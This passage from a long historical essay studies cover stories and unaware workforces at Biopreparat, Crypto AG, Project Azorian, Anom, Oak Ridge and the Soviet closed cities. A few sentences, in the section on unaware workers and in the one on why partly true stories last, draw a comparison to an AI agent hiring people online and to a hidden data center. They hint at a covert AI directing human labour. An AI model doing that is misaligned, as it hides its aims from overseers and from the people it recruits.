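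The KGB's claim had been true until November 1969, when President Nixon ended the United States' offensive program. Leitenberg recounts that after Nixon's announcement, American intelligence kept using a double agent to pass Moscow messages about a secret American program that did not exist, until officials in Washington found out and stopped it in 1971. He concludes from his interviews that the messages had no effect on the Soviet decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes the 2012 book as saying, less firmly, that they may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held.

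Biopreparat's cover survived among foreign governments until Pasechnik defected in 1989. Their intelligence about the program had been poor until then, and in the 1970s it was often close to useless. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying the program to Western leaders after the defection, though Politburo documents prove that he knew of it. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted it in 1992, but Russian officials later returned to the closed legend that the work had been purely defensive.

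### Silver Pharm

A much smaller Russian case is more recent and less certain. Nadezhda Zavyalova, a veterinarian, worked for a St. Petersburg company called IFK Silver Pharm from 2012 to 2014, according to her account in The Insider's *We were told we were developing antidotes*. Her husband found the job on Avito, a Russian classifieds site. The company wanted a secretary but offered her a post as a junior research associate when it learned of her training. A man she took to be from the Military Medical Academy interviewed her after hours, barely looked at her diplomas and showed her around the laboratories. When she joined, she heard that the company was developing antidotes for use after a chemical attack.

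Her daily work fitted that account. She and her colleagues exposed rats to a poison, waited ten or fifteen minutes, treated some of them and recorded what happened. She diluted the medicines but never prepared the poisons. She remembers working with gases including chlorine and phosgene, and almost always with atropine, a standard antidote to nerve agents. Anyone testing antidotes would have to poison some animals. The story also explained why officers kept turning up with "classified" briefcases, since an army would want antidotes too.

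Zavyalova says she had no clearance. Somebody once suggested she get a low-level one, but she didn't pursue it because she wanted to travel abroad. Another team, a senior researcher with two assistants, had its own rooms and mixed the substances. When she asked one of them what he was making, he said it was a kind of medicine. She never learned what was in the compound's main building. She once asked a colleague about it as they walked past, and an officer behind them told her she didn't need to know.

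Some facts about Silver Pharm were hard to explain if it was an antidote company. It made no medicines. In some experiments, she says, a colleague would let slip that the customer expected the antidote to fail, and the staff altered the results to match. She describes this as keeping clients happy, and at the time she seems to have seen it as bad science rather than as a sign of what the clients wanted.

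The Insider goes further than Zavyalova, saying that Russia used the company as a cover for testing chemical weapons, including Novichok, the type of nerve agent used against the former double agent Sergei Skripal in England. Its argument rests largely on the fact that Silver Pharm shared an address with a Defense Ministry institute of military medicine. The Insider also says the institute's head advised the military intelligence unit behind the poisonings. Zavyalova thinks she recognized him from photographs as one of the company's visitors.

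The documents The Insider shows support part of her account. Her employment record confirms that she worked there, and a list of government contracts names the institute and the Military Medical Academy among Silver Pharm's customers. No document or second employee confirms what she heard when she joined, or how the teams were kept apart. She does not say that she ever handled Novichok. The Insider also consulted Alexander Polupan, a doctor who helped treat the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after his poisoning. He thought the staff might have been looking for poisons that resist treatment, but said it was unclear whether the aim was to kill the animals or to find ways of saving them.

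The explanation she got may therefore have been true of her own experiments, whatever the company's purpose was. She believed it while she worked there and for years afterwards, and realized only after leaving Russia in 2022 that she had worked at what was essentially a military facility. She believes that the other junior associates knew as little as she did and that the senior ones knew more.

### Why a partly true story lasts

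Outsiders usually test a cover story on the part they can see. At the Greenbrier, that part was television repair, and Forsythe's men could do it. If they had only pretended, the first hotel guest with a bad picture could have started people talking. A real sideline produces results, invoices, tools and satisfied customers in the normal course of work, so nobody has to fake results each time someone asks for them.

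Most people don't have to lie if they believe the cover story. An anti-plague scientist who told a visitor that his institute worked only on defense was saying what he believed, and he would have said the same under hostile questioning. A hotel clerk who said that the men from Forsythe fixed televisions was right. People who have to remember an invented story will eventually contradict one another, probably sooner if there are more of them. Unaware workers are therefore useful for more than their labor, because they tell the story sincerely.

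Physical evidence may not tell a suspicious visitor what a site is for. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured American biological weapons buildings that the government was turning into cancer laboratories. According to Zilinskas, the conversion had hardly begun and the rooms looked much as the Army had left them. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial, and his party did not seem impressed. The American account was true, but what the visitors saw could not prove it, because cancer researchers and weapons researchers can use many of the same rooms. The same difficulty helped protect Biopreparat's false cover story.

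It is hard to say how much being partly true helps a cover story last. The catalyst story at Y-12 was entirely false and lasted until the government announced the bomb, but it had to last only about two years, among people who had promised not to talk. At Biopreparat, the KGB discouraged questions, and there was very little to explain at the Greenbrier. These sites differed too much for a fair comparison, so the case for partly true stories rests more on how people check what they hear than on how long each story lasted.

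The true part of a cover story has to be real work, which takes time and resources. Bugas's crew spent only a little time on televisions, but Biopreparat needed laboratories and scientists that could plausibly have been making vaccines. A buried data center would need almost no extra work, because its operators could truthfully call it a data center, which would explain the power supply, the cooling, the guards and the absence of any visible product. The cover story would have to be false only about whom the data center was run for.

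## Workers who did not know who owned or directed the enterprise

Crypto AG's cover story was false only about who owned and directed the company. Its staff designed, built and sold cipher machines, and a visitor to the headquarters near Zug would have seen nothing out of place. But from June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each owned half of the company, and many of its machines had weaknesses that let both agencies read customers' messages.

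Most of the evidence comes from a 96-page history that the CIA finished in 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), written for The Washington Post, draws on both and on interviews with former employees. People who were proud of the operation produced the histories, so the claims of success in them need some caution. The basic facts are much firmer. GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, obtained the CIA history and compared it with secret Swiss files. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), GPDel accepts the history as genuine, though it found mistakes in the account of Switzerland.

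### Who owned Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, hid his ownership of the company long before he sold it. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* says he did this to avoid tax. A Liechtenstein holding company owned Crypto AG, and on paper an entity of a local law firm, Marxer and Goop, owned the holding company. The firm had actually passed the shares to Hagelin's foundation. They were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them, so no register had to name him. Anyone who asked about the owner reached a lawyer who would not discuss a client's affairs.

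Hagelin had also been helping American intelligence since the early 1950s by restricting sales of his best machines. When he neared eighty, the CIA and the BND bought him out for about \$5.75 million. The same law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares. According to the BND history, the firm was paid an annual fee more for its silence than for its work. Wealthy families used Liechtenstein in the same way, so the agencies did not have to invent a reason for the secrecy.

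The BND later decided that the risk was too great. Miller reports that it agreed in September 1993 to sell its half to the CIA for \$17 million, while Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership to June 30, 1994. The first date probably marks the agreement and the second the transfer. The employer remained Crypto AG throughout, so a foreign government could sell its stake without the staff needing to know that it had ever owned one.

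### The few who knew

Crypto AG had more than 180 employees at the end of the 1960s and more than 250 by the mid-1970s. When the agencies set up a new board in 1970, only one member knew about them: Sture Nyberg, who already ran the company from day to day. Later chief executives knew too, and by the 1990s so did some other senior managers. Probably no more than a handful of people inside the company knew at any one time.

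More people knew outside the company than inside it. They included the lawyers, the intelligence officers who met in Munich to decide what to do with the company, and American and German codebreakers. Siemens, the German engineering group, advised Crypto AG on business and technical matters in exchange for 5 percent of Crypto's sales. Motorola repaired faulty designs, and the Americans told Crypto's chief executive that Motorola was doing this for their intelligence services. The histories also list Israel, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain as governments that knew of the operation or received intelligence from it.

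Even people close to the company could be kept out of this circle. American officials hid their partnership with Hagelin from his son Bo, who handled sales in the Americas, because they thought him unpredictable. In the early 1980s, a CIA officer named Richard Schroeder spent several days removing incriminating papers from Hagelin's office, and visitors were told he was a historian interested in the founder's life.

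### How rigged designs reached honest engineers

An electronic cipher machine of this kind generates a long stream of characters that looks random and combines it with the message. The receiving machine has the same settings, so it can generate the same stream and remove it from the message. In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, realized that someone could design a circuit whose stream looked endless but repeated itself fairly soon.

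A simple case shows why repetition is dangerous. Suppose that the machine adds the same stretch of stream, $k$, to two different messages, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and sends $c_1$ and $c_2$. An eavesdropper can subtract one from the other:

$$c_1 - c_2 = (p_1 + k) - (p_2 + k) = p_1 - p_2$$

The stream has cancelled out, leaving only the difference between two ordinary-language texts. A codebreaker can often separate the texts by guessing likely words. The customer notices nothing because the machine still encrypts and decrypts every message correctly.

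In 1967, three years before the sale, Crypto AG released the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed entirely. The company later made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weak one for the rest. Someone who assembled, sold or repaired the weak version could do the job well for decades without finding anything wrong. But the engineers in research and development had to understand the algorithms to build prototypes around them.

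The algorithms came from outside, and executives often let the engineers believe that they came from Siemens under its consulting contract. That explained the outside help well, but not why the flaws were so easy to find or why managers kept stopping the engineers from fixing them, when a company that sells secrecy should want them fixed.

Peter Frutiger, one of the engineers, had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. He made several trips to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints, and apparently repaired the weaknesses there without permission. The NSA then complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, fired Frutiger in 1977. The CIA was furious about the firing because Frutiger had worked out the secret, and it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

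Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, a talented electrical engineer, the following year. NSA officials objected that she was "too bright to remain unwitting." She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested the company's machines and became convinced that they could break one of them by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unreadable. Fifty machines with the new algorithm had left the production line before executives noticed. The executives put the weak algorithm back into the rest and sold the fifty to banks to keep them from foreign governments.

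Wagner eventually told a small group of researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted." This quieted them, because they took it as confirmation that the German government was restricting the technology, which was partly true. Like Biopreparat's story about secret defensive research, Wagner's admission gave people who had noticed something an explanation they could accept. They still did not know that those interfering with the company also owned it, or that the CIA was an equal partner in that ownership.

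### The irreplaceable man

By the end of the 1970s, the agencies had concluded that they could not keep interfering from a distance. Whenever a manager passed on an order, the engineers were likely to dispute it, and the manager could not win the argument on technical grounds. The agencies needed someone inside the company whom the engineers would respect.

Swedish intelligence suggested Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor in Stockholm with a reputation in cryptology, who had liked America since he was an exchange student there. In 1979 he went to Munich for what he thought were interviews with executives from Crypto and Siemens. When the others left for lunch, two men kept him behind and asked whether he now understood who really owned the company. He later said his world fell apart at that moment, but he agreed to join before he left the room.

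Widman became Crypto's scientific adviser. Every six weeks he met American and German codebreakers in secret, agreed on changes with them, and took the designs back to the engineers. The agencies wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them. The CIA history calls him "the irreplaceable man" and says nobody in the company could challenge his technical standing. He could also calm customers. After the Falklands War in 1982, he persuaded the Argentines that the Americans had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that Argentina's main Crypto machine was still safe.

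Nobody could tell from the work who owned the company. The engineers became suspicious because the owner's orders made no commercial sense, and the more skilled they were, the sooner they noticed. If the CIA had wanted only the profits, the engineers would have had much less to notice.

### What the Swiss authorities knew

In 1977 Crypto's former head of research and development went to the Swiss federal police through officers he knew from military service. He told them, correctly, that German and American intelligence services owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export, but this made almost no difference. GPDel does not name him, though the date and the accusation fit Frutiger.

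The police consulted the army's signals office, which in April 1979 recommended getting a suspect machine from abroad and analyzing it. That took until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine's circuits did not match the user documentation. An examiner can find a weakness without being able to tell whether it is deliberate.

A second chance came after Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, in Tehran in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the owners or the weaknesses. In *Operation Rubicon*, Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring ask what duty of care the agencies owed to employees who did not know they were being sent into such danger. The BND secretly supplied the \$1 million that Crypto paid for his release. Crypto dismissed him a few months after he came home, and he took his suspicions to the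 press.

The police questioned Bühler again in 1994, along with 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of the group could report alleged tampering, and the rest had heard rumors. In May 1995 the police closed their inquiry without finding out who owned the company. The trail had ended at a Liechtenstein foundation with some West German capital. An ordinary employee who looked up the company, without the police's power to question directors, had little chance of identifying the owner.

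Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto AG, and could have told the workers. It was also learning how to read messages from the weak machines. But it told the police that it had no indication of foreign intelligence services behind the company. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew, and no defense minister heard about it until August 2019. GPDel concluded that the later cooperation with the Americans was legal but made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did, and that hiding it from ministers was wrong. It also recommended that politicians consider the consequences for a company's employees before any similar operation.

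The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018, according to officials who spoke to Miller. Andreas Linde, the Swedish entrepreneur who bought the international business, said he had not known about the CIA's role until reporters told him. His firm dismissed its entire staff in July 2020, after the Swiss government acted against the export business, according to Crypto Museum.

### Project Azorian

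In a project called Azorian, the CIA tried to recover K-129, a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the North Pacific in 1968 in about three miles of water. The project needed an enormous ship with a derrick, miles of steel pipe and an opening in the bottom of the hull, which nobody could build unseen. Howard Hughes, a famous and reclusive billionaire, let the CIA hide its role behind his name, and the public heard that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* would mine the seabed for manganese nodules, which are metal-rich lumps of rock.

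The mining story accounted for almost everything about the ship. A mining company would also need the derrick and the pipe, and would want to keep its methods from competitors. Hughes was known for strange and secretive ventures, and he had no public shareholders who might ask when this one would make money.

The unaware workers were mostly on land. Shipyard workers in Pennsylvania could build a mining ship from its drawings, and suppliers could fill orders for pipe and machinery, without knowing about the submarine. The crew that sailed the empty ship to California did not need to know about it either. These people were wrong about both the ship's purpose and who was directing the project. Senior engineers at the main contractors had to know, because they were designing a giant claw to fit a particular wreck.

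The recovery crew also had to know the ship's real purpose. In the summer of 1974 they were to close the claw around a Soviet submarine, lift it into the ship and take the wreckage apart, with a risk of radioactive contamination. They would have known the story about nodules was false as soon as they saw the submarine. The CIA therefore had to vet and brief the men it needed for the recovery, so far more people knew the truth than at Crypto AG. Part of the submarine broke away during the lift, and the ship recovered only a section.

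The workers did not expose the project. Burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles in June 1974, and the CIA feared they had taken a document about the ship. Reporters followed the case, and the Los Angeles Times published a first, partly mistaken story in February 1975. Fuller accounts in March ended the plan to go back for the rest of the submarine.

### The factory in Malaysia

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that sold uranium enrichment equipment to Libya and other customers. Part of Libya's order went to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a workshop in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, which made aluminum parts for gas centrifuges. These are fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

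According to findings the Malaysian police published in February 2004, the contract came through a trading company in Dubai, and the man behind it was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who worked with Khan. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the work at the factory and took his drawings with him when he left, supposedly to protect trade secrets. A machinist needs a part's dimensions, material and tolerances, which can be given without mentioning a centrifuge. With Tinner there to answer questions, the workers could make good parts without ever having seen the machine or knowing who the customer was.

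The police concluded that the company had not known what it was making. That is plausible for the machinists but less certain for the managers, because the prime minister's son was a major shareholder in the parent group, which made the case awkward for the police to investigate. The work ended after American and British intelligence tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts and had the German-owned freighter carrying it, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy in October 2003. A Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012 for their role in the network. Tinner said he had been helping the CIA, so the exposure may have begun with one of the few people at the factory who knew what it was making.

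### Anom

The FBI secretly controlled Anom, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. An informant who had been developing the phone offered it to the bureau in 2018, after the authorities shut down a rival company. The FBI and the Australian police arranged for a hidden feature that sent them a copy of every message. By June 2021, more than 12,000 phones were in use in over 100 countries. Police then announced more than 800 arrests.

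The sellers knew their product and their customers well. Some were respected criminals whose recommendation persuaded others to buy, and American prosecutors charged 17 people with running or distributing the service. The sellers were wrong only about who was behind it, so they believed they were helping drug traffickers avoid the police when each phone they sold let the police monitor another trafficker.

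What the developers knew is less clear. Some programmers apparently believed they were making a secure messaging app for ordinary businesses. If so, they were wrong about who the customers were as well as who they were working for. This account comes from journalism, not court findings. It is plausible, because a company might have good reasons to archive its employees' messages, and a programmer could build that feature without asking who would read the archive. But somebody had to decide where the copies went, and the informant and the police knew where they went.

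Anom's secret did not really leak. An anonymous blogger warned in March 2021 that the app was sending data to suspicious places, but the FBI itself ended the operation three months later, when its legal authority to receive the messages was running out.

### Sabotage by message

Since 2024, European governments have accused Russia of using messaging apps, especially Telegram, to recruit people for arson, vandalism and surveillance. Russia denies it. The recruits are often young, short of money or already involved in petty crime, and they may do only one job. Some say they did not know that a state was paying them, or which state it was.

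In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held goods for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organized the attack, had been in contact over Telegram with the Russian mercenary organization Wagner Group. He admitted the arson and an offense under Britain's National Security Act, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. A jury had convicted three other men of aggravated arson, which prosecutors could prove without showing that the men knew whom the fire was for. Earl had to know something about who was behind the attack to organize it, but someone could carry the petrol without knowing this.

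In a similar case in Lithuania, a Ukrainian teenager placed an incendiary device in an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024 after somebody promised him money and a car. Prosecutors traced the order through intermediaries to Russian military intelligence. In November 2025, a court sentenced him to more than three years in prison.

Defendants in such cases have a reason to exaggerate their ignorance, since it is better to have been deceived than to have knowingly worked as a foreign agent. Many could probably have guessed who they were working for and preferred not to. Their choice not to ask is also useful to the principal, and it costs very little to obtain. Crypto AG gave its engineers good salaries and the use of a sailboat. A saboteur's employer offers a few hundred or a few thousand euros, and any deception has to last no longer than a night.

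### The five cases compared

| Case | How long it lasted | Who was informed | What the unaware people did | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 1970 to 2018 | A handful inside a firm of about 250, and a larger circle outside | Designed, built, sold and repaired cipher machines | An arrest and press reports in the 1990s; leaked intelligence histories in 2020 |
| Project Azorian | Early 1970s to 1975 | The recovery crew, senior contractors and CIA staff | Built and supplied the ship | A burglary, then the press |
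| SCOPE | About two years, to 2003 | At least Tahir and Tinner | Machined metal parts | Foreign intelligence and a seized shipment |
| Anom | About three years, to 2021 | The informant and police | Sold phones and apparently wrote software | The FBI's own announcement |
| Online sabotage | Often days or weeks per recruit | Handlers and sometimes a local organizer | Arson, vandalism and surveillance | Arrests and phone records |

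Crypto AG lasted much longer than the others partly because it was a real business. Its staff had careers there, and its customers needed spare parts and new models. Azorian and SCOPE each had one job to finish. The saboteurs' task was a crime, so the police started looking for them as soon as they had done it, regardless of who was paying them.

The durations are not a fair sample, because they leave out fronts that are still secret, which may have lasted longer than any of these. On the other hand, ventures that collapsed in their first month probably left few records. Crypto AG therefore shows that a hidden owner can keep a skilled workforce for nearly fifty years, but not that this is likely.

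Unaware workers seldom brought down the principal on their own. Frutiger and Bühler came closest, but Crypto AG outlasted both their accusations by decades. More of the damage came from records, intelligence work and people who already knew the secret. Unaware workers therefore seem safer for a principal than informed ones, although Crypto AG's skilled engineers still needed constant management.

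In all five cases, informed humans stood between the principal and the workers. Wagner and Widman turned the agencies' wishes into orders that a company might give. Tinner was on the factory floor, and the informant ran Anom as if it were his own business. At the Greenbrier, the front company's staff were informed. The online recruiters had the least contact with their workers. Some recruits never met the person who hired them and saw only messages and a payment. Someone hired by an AI agent through an online platform sees no more than that. In the recruiters' case, however, a human handler had chosen the target, and the work was a single crude act that left nothing to maintain.

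## Fences, vetting and limits on talk at Oak Ridge, Hanford and the Soviet closed cities

The roughly 75,000 people at Oak Ridge shared buses, cafeterias and dance floors, and many had noticed something odd. They could compare notes, unlike a saboteur who takes a job over Telegram and may never meet another recruit. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2005)*, the chemist repeats an estimate that 3,000 boxcars a month came in full and went out empty. The railroad people kept wondering why. The product left a couple of times a week in a briefcase chained to the wrist of an Army lieutenant in plain clothes.

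A railroad man knew about the boxcars, a calutron operator knew about the magnets, and a chemist knew that the material was uranium. The chemist could probably have guessed what the plant was for, and the other two might have guessed it with his help. To prevent such conversations, the Army chose whom to let in, kept groups of workers apart, and taught them that talking about the job was disloyal and might be a crime.

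### Vetting in a hurry

Every worker, from scientists to construction laborers, had to sign a pledge of silence, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. John Lansdale, the lawyer who became Groves's head of security, and his agents also investigated people's backgrounds. The U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* credits him with 400,000 such investigations.

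That is well short of the project's roughly 610,000 hires. Rehires may explain some of the gap, but even fewer of the investigations covered people who were hired. Some must have concerned rejected applicants, since Wellerstein says Oak Ridge and Hanford turned away a huge number. If both figures are right, many people started work without a full investigation. This fits the National Counterintelligence Center's account, in which most employees went through a routine clearance. Agents looked harder only if the clearance turned up something worrying or too little information, or if the employee was a scientist or technician who had recently come from abroad.

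Groves cleared people despite unfavorable reports when he needed them enough. In July 1943 he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "without delay," although a counterintelligence officer had concluded that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves thought Oppenheimer was loyal and essential to the project. Vetting also missed the Soviet spies at Los Alamos. It probably did more to keep out people with obvious problems than to identify determined spies.

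### Half a million departures

By the end of 1946, more than 560,000 people had left the Manhattan Project, which never employed more than 125,310 at once. Many left because their part of the construction was finished, but people also quit or lost their jobs throughout the war. Wellerstein gives average turnover rates for three groups.

| Workforce | Monthly turnover | Resignations for each dismissal | Share of a starting group still there after a year |
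|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford construction | 20% | 3 | 7% |
| Oak Ridge construction | 17% | 2 | 11% |
| Oak Ridge operations | 6.6% | 1.3 | 44% |

The last column is calculated from his rates. If a fraction $t$ of the workers leaves each month, and all are equally likely to leave, the share remaining after a year is $(1-t)^{12}$. In practice new arrivals probably left soonest, so more of the longer-serving workers would have stayed than the table suggests.

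Turnover on this scale is bad for secrecy because everyone who leaves takes some knowledge of the project to a place where its guards can't watch them, and every replacement has to be vetted. At the average rate for Oak Ridge operations, nearly 1,500 of Y-12's 22,400 employees would have left each month. The project could tolerate this because each person who left knew little. A carpenter who left Hanford after three months could describe little more than a very large concrete building in the desert. The plant operators had seen more, but they left much more slowly.

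Most people who resigned from Hanford construction had ordinary reasons. Illness accounted for 26 percent of resignations, moving elsewhere for 19 percent and another job for 14 percent. Only 2 percent complained about wages. In a 1986 interview, Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor at the plant, remembered drunkenness, depression and nervous breakdowns. "It was almost like being in prison," he said, and described barbed wire around the camp and some husbands and wives living apart.

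Secrecy also led some workers to quit. In its history of its personnel work, the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, lists security among the causes of turnover. Other war plants could keep people on the job by telling them how much their work mattered, but the District could not. Some workers drew their own conclusions. After two months, one man announced that he had been watching two smokestacks, which were actually air intakes, and had never seen any smoke. "There's something funny going on around here and I'm getting out," he said.

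The District opened exit interview offices in August 1943. Interviewers asked people why they were quitting and tried to persuade the good workers to return or take another job on the same site. Anyone who left while the project still needed them could be refused a certificate of availability, and without one they could not get other work for sixty days. The District treated these as manpower measures, but they also helped secrecy because fewer people left and fewer newcomers replaced them. However, a worker who moved to a different job on the same site, though already cleared, now knew two fragments of the secret.

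Money kept workers on the job at least as well as persuasion did. In August 1943 DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, cut the construction week from 58 hours to 48 against Groves's advice. Many more steamfitters and electricians began leaving because they had lost their overtime. Groves ordered a 54-hour week, and turnover fell.

### Keeping groups apart

Long, low, parallel ridges divide Oak Ridge into valleys, so the Army could put the town in one valley and the plants in others. Wilcox says this made the site easier to fence and might have saved the town if a plant had blown up. Groves decided not to build the main plutonium reactors in Tennessee because traces of radioactivity would have reached Knoxville and revealed the project. He put them at Hanford, on a site of about 500,000 acres instead of 60,000.

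Visitors and residents needed a pass to get through the gates of Oak Ridge. Inside the plants, workers wore photo badges whose color and markings showed where they could go. Civilian guards handled much of the security. From July 1944 one company of military police, usually 62 to 190 soldiers, helped at each of the two production sites, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. This was a small force for so much land, and while the guards could watch the gates and the sensitive buildings, they could not have watched everyone.

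The fences and badges separated employees from one another as well as from the public. Wilcox worked in the chemistry building at Y-12 and knew nothing about the calutrons, the magnets or the silver in their coils. He could see the "big red buildings" that held them, but had no idea what went on inside. The District treated its suppliers the same way, telling plant managers to divide their raw material orders among several firms and not letting manufacturers make and assemble an item in the same place.

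### Limits on talk

Despite the fences, a chemist could still sit next to an operator on the bus, so security staff constantly reminded people to keep quiet. They used films, handbills, slips in pay envelopes, stickers on telephones and editorials in the project's newspapers. A well-known billboard at Oak Ridge told workers to leave behind whatever they saw, did and heard there.

The District also placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants to listen to what people said. Others posed as hotel clerks, electricians, painters and gamblers. Ordinary residents reported on each other too. Ray Smith, the Y-12 historian, tells of a man who described his instructions at a club meeting long after the war. If he heard anyone discussing the project, he had to write down who said what and where on a card and send it to the "ACME Finance Company." If he heard nothing all week, he sent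 a blank card. When he asked whether anyone else had done this, about half the room raised their hands.

People who join a history club are not a fair sample of a wartime workforce, so their accounts do not show that half of Oak Ridge's workers were informants. The blank cards were clever because they showed the office that an informant was still paying attention, and because nobody could tell from an envelope whether its sender had reported a neighbor. Workers who knew there were informants could not tell who they were, so it was safest to stick to harmless subjects such as baseball.

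Evidence of mail and telephone monitoring is better for Los Alamos than for Oak Ridge and Hanford. According to OSTI, censors at Los Alamos read all personal mail from December 1943, and the security office listened to some long-distance calls. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the other two sites also had some mail censorship, but that it is much less well documented. It may have been patchy. There is even less evidence that anyone routinely listened to telephone calls at those two sites.

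Some people lost their jobs for talking. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve* describes a young secretary at Oak Ridge who wrote to her uncle that the war would end soon, once "the product" was finished. She left the letter on a bus, somebody found it, and her employer fired her. She had revealed almost nothing, and she was caught by chance rather than by a censor. The usual response, though, was a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act, according to the official history that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. Among construction workers at Hanford, about a quarter of dismissals were for unsatisfactory work and the rest were for chronic absence. If managers there fired anyone for careless talk, they fired too few people to show up in the figures.

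Newspapers could have undone this secrecy by printing something that helped workers interpret what they had seen. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked American editors and broadcasters to voluntarily avoid mentioning atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and a list of related subjects. Groves had been reluctant, understandably, since any editor who read the list learned what sort of secret the government was keeping. The censors allowed some local news near Oak Ridge and Hanford. Everyone there knew that the Army had taken farms for something, so a newspaper that never mentioned it would have looked strange.

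### What a worker stood to lose

The Army owned the town of Oak Ridge and its houses, and provided movie theaters, tennis courts, nursery schools and subsidized buses. It did this mainly to stop people leaving, but the housing also gave workers a reason to keep quiet, because anyone fired for talking would lose their wages and soon have to find a new home at a time when housing was scarce.

The Army dealt more harshly with men it suspected of more than carelessness. When agents identified employees at the Berkeley laboratory who were passing information to the Soviet Union, the laboratory dismissed them. The Army then drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where officers could watch them. The District also kept track of soldiers who had left the project, so that nobody would send them to Europe or anywhere else the enemy might capture them.

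Civilians had more freedom and could argue with their employer, strike and leave. Construction workers on the project had stopped work fifty-one times in labor disputes by the end of 1946, although they lost only about a tenth of one percent of their potential working time. The District sent representatives to union meetings and, with the unions' permission, read some of their official letters.

### Chelyabinsk-40 and Arzamas-16

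The Soviet government began building its first plutonium plant in the southern Urals soon after the war. It called the town beside the plant Chelyabinsk-40 (now Ozersk). Arzamas-16, the bomb designers' town at Sarov, grew up from 1946 around a former monastery. Both code names were a kind of postal address, taken from larger cities some distance away. People from Chelyabinsk-40 were supposed to tell strangers that they lived in Chelyabinsk.

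Leaving a town off the map could hide it from people in Moscow or Washington, but not from those who lived next to the fence. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and later dissident who moved to Arzamas-16 in 1950, recalls in his *Memoirs* that local peasants thought the government was trying out communism behind the wire. Project officials in the United States recorded a similar rumor, that Eleanor Roosevelt was setting up a model socialist community at Oak Ridge.

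Prisoners did much of the building at both Soviet sites. At Chelyabinsk-40 they worked alongside conscripts in construction battalions and ethnic Germans whom the government had deported during the war. Prisoners couldn't resign, so the interior ministry, which ran the camps, didn't have the turnover problem that the American sites had. But a prisoner who went home after finishing his sentence would know where the secret town was. Sakharov writes that the authorities therefore exiled released prisoners to Magadan, in the far northeast, and other places where they could do no harm by talking.

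Officials chose the scientists, engineers and plant operators carefully. These workers were not prisoners, but they could not leave freely. In the early years, residents of Chelyabinsk-40 needed special permission to go outside the zone, even for a family visit, and usually did not get it. These rules eased in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death. Gates, passes and the secret police remained, but people could take holidays elsewhere.

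By then the towns had become attractive places to live. Historian Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013), which draws on regional archives and interviews, compares Ozersk with Richland, the town for Hanford's permanent employees. Brown argues that both governments won the loyalty of plant workers and their families by giving them comfortable, exclusive towns. Ozersk had good apartments and schools, little crime, and better food in its shops than the surrounding region. In exchange, residents gave up freedoms and accepted risks, including radiation from the plant. Soldiers, prisoners and other temporary workers did much of the dirtiest work without sharing the benefits.

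This changed what the fence was for. In 1949 a resident might have wanted to get out, but twenty years later he was more likely to worry about being expelled, as the authorities did expel people who drank, broke the law or seemed unreliable. After the Soviet Union collapsed, most residents of Ozersk wanted to keep the city closed.

### What people in the closed cities knew

Many people in the Soviet closed cities knew or could guess what they were making. The physicists at Arzamas-16 designed nuclear weapons and went to watch the tests. The engineers who ran the reactors at Chelyabinsk-40 knew that they were producing plutonium and what it was for. The most important part of the secret that Groves had kept was public after Hiroshima, and in 1946 a Moscow publisher brought out a Russian translation of the American government's technical account of the bomb project. A bright technician in a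 guarded plant in the Urals could therefore make a good guess about the plant's purpose.

Secrecy still limited what people knew. Staff used code words for materials, kept to their own sections and did not discuss work at home. A shop assistant or a schoolteacher would have known much less than an engineer. Even senior scientists could be unaware of important facts. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied, but only a few people at Arzamas-16 knew this. Many of their colleagues worked on the bomb for years believing the design was their own. Yulii Khariton, the laboratory's scientific director, publicly acknowledged the design's origin in 1992.

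Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many residents of either town understood its purpose. The share must have been far higher than at wartime Oak Ridge, where perhaps 3 percent had some idea.

### Consent and coercion

The two programs were of similar size, but Wellerstein suspects that fewer of the Soviet workers could quit over pay or conditions. The Americans had to assume that almost any construction worker might be in another state the next month, so they told him as little as possible. The Soviet authorities could tell a plant operator more because he would not be leaving.

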